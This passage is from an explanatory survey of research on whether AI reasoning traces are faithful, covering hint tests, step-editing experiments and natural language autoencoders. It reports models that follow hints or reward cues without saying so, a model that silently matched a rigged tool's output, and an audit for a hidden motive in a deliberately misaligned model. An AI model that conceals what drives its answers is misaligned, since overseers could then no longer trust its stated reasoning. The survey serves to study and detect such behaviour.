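In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published its own hint test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of hint. On average, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of a hint in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. These rates are somewhat higher than Mehta's 20.7%, but they cover only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and they are corrected for chance switches. They are therefore much stronger evidence that written reasoning omits things that influenced the model's answer.

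In later reports on new models, Anthropic said that the test was no longer useful because the models rarely followed the hints. A July 2026 re-run on 30 models, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, disputes this. All the Claude models it tested still followed hints, though less often than older ones had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to a wrong answer marked with a black square on 24% of eligible questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI shows only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

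In the re-run, the rates also depended on which model judged the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus judged far fewer of the same explanations faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate from Claude 3 Opus was close to Anthropic's published figure, while Claude Opus 4.8 rated the reasoning as much more faithful.

In all 30 models, the reasoning disclosed a hint less often when the hint was correct than when it was wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points. Some of these models might have found the right answer on a second attempt anyway, so the researcher removed every question that a model ever got right without the hint. The gap shrank to 19 points but remained in every model. Shortcuts, by definition, point to the right answer on the training and test data, so tests with wrong hints may overestimate how often models disclose them.

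### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Written reasoning can also fail when a model reaches an answer early and then writes steps that don't affect it. Researchers test whether the steps matter by changing them.

One way to test how much a model needs its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) stops the reasoning after each step and makes the model answer at once. The earliest point at which it answers correctly shows how much of the text it needed. The paper also deletes one step at a time to see whether the answer changes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) makes cuts at steps that seem to continue a story after the model has settled on an answer. These cuts preserved or improved the answer more often than cuts at comparable steps elsewhere, which suggests that many of these steps were narration.

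However, deleting a single step can make it seem less important than it is. If a model works out a total in one step and checks it in another, deleting either step leaves the total in the text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one important step often had little effect because the model could recover the answer from the others.

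Researchers can instead replace a step with a different one and predict the new answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on problems that take two to six steps. Editing the text changed the answer in 88.2% of cases. Leaving the text alone and replacing the model's internal state at the words of the step produced the predicted answer in 78.3% of cases, compared with 9% to 13% for replacements at random positions. Most of the steps mattered by either measure, but the paper concludes that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on them. However, a replacement in one layer could also miss information stored elsewhere.

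How much a model's written steps affect its answer seems to depend on the task. An early Anthropic study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of its tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted wrong steps and found that they affected the answer more when the task was hard for the model. Both results make sense if a model relies less on written steps when it can solve the problem without them. But in the Qwen study, a weaker model's steps mattered less as problems got harder.

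An answer can depend on every written step even when the reasoning omits the cue that influenced it. For example, a hint that the answer is A may lead the model to write a one-sided argument for A. Editing the argument would change the answer, so the explanation would pass all of these tests, but the reader would not learn why the model argued for A.

### Putting an internal state into words

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that does not rely on the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the internal state h from one layer at one word and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the state. Training adjusts both copies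 to bring the rebuilt state ĥ closer to h. The researchers measure success by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score would also reward a code that no person could read. To prevent that, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. They found little evidence of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the verbalizer's texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

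The texts often contain made-up details about what the model has read, and training did not make these rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the texts for neighbouring words. They use the texts to form hypotheses, which they then test in other ways.

Further evidence supported several of these hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested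 that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

The researchers also ran a test similar to a hint test, in which they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system message containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA texts mentioned it. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a text, rebuilt the model's state from the original and edited versions, and added the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's actual state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

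Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method (NLAs) as turning Claude's "thoughts into text". It also reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

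### What successful reconstruction leaves open

In October 2026 Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score cannot show whether a text explains anything. In their example, a text describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state, so the second, about what the state does, could be false without lowering the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that training does not require a text to rule out other accounts of the same state.

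If the one-line classifier stores shape and hue as two numbers, its internal state for the first digit in red is (1, 1), whatever the value of a. A reconstructor can rebuild this state perfectly from the text "the first digit, in red; the shape decides the answer". The claim that the shape decides the answer is true when a = 0.9 and false when a = 0.2, but the reconstruction score is 1 in both cases, because a only affects what the classifier computes from this state.

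Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the developers do not rely on reconstruction alone. They object that independent checks are hardest to find where auditors most need them. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. When they made prompts more realistic, the NLA texts tended to mention testing less often. This is useful evidence, but a state that records only how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way.

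Editing the reward text is a stronger check because it changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that this connects the state to the choice without showing that the state is a belief about rewards. The connection may be enough to detect a shortcut, since an inspector needs to know whether information about the reward affects the answer, whether or not the state counts as a belief. Šekrst and Geld recommend this kind of edit as a routine test. If changing a claim in the text does not change the rebuilt state, they would mark the claim as unverified. If the state does change, the inspector can add the difference to the model's state and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

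Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLA texts reveal that a hint caused an error. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had caused the error. A second model had to determine this from the NLA text. Its performance improved during the first 100 training steps and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method helped on this test. On two other tests, including one about the methods a model uses to solve mathematics problems, the texts became less informative later in training while reconstruction continued to improve.

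Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the internal state may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They also found that NLAs can reveal information the model does not readily report. For example, Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from NLA texts than from the essay itself. NLAs can therefore show what information a model has encoded, but these results give less reason to trust their explanations of why the model gave an answer.

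### When a mention counts, and why silence counts for little

A verbal explanation can easily meet the first premise, because it can name both the rule and the cue, but someone still has to decide whether the cue is a shortcut. For example, following a professor's opinion may be sensible if the user only wants the best available answer, but it is a shortcut if the task is to solve the problem independently.

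When a model writes that it relied on such a cue, this counts against the claim that it solves the task as intended. The inspector still needs to check that the model depended on the cue, because a model can notice a cue without using it. In Mehta's main experiment, 1,331 responses mentioned the wrong hint and still gave the correct answer. To check, the inspector should remove the cue and ask again. If the answer reliably changes, the model depended on the cue for that question, and a claim that it never uses the cue is false. If the answer doesn't change, the mention may have been part of an explanation that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A mention is weaker evidence if the model was told to produce it.

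An explanation that doesn't mention a cue does little to distinguish a model that uses the cue from one that doesn't. Suppose an inspector thinks a model is equally likely to use a cue or not. Suppose also that a model that uses the cue mentions it 25% of the time, about the average Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that a model that doesn't use it never mentions it. An explanation with no mention of the cue then raises the probability that the model doesn't use it from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.375), or about 0.57. With a mention rate of 90%, the same explanation would raise it to 0.91. As with heatmaps, further explanations from the same model that don't mention the cue add less evidence than independent ones would.

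A mention rate from one test may not transfer to another. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 models cues about a preference. All 15 disclosed a cue more often when it was explicit than when it was implied, and more often when it came from the user than when the same words came from a tool. A shortcut learned in training may be even harder to disclose, because a model can quote a hint in its prompt, but a habit of associating certain wording with certain answers may not appear anywhere in the text it reads.
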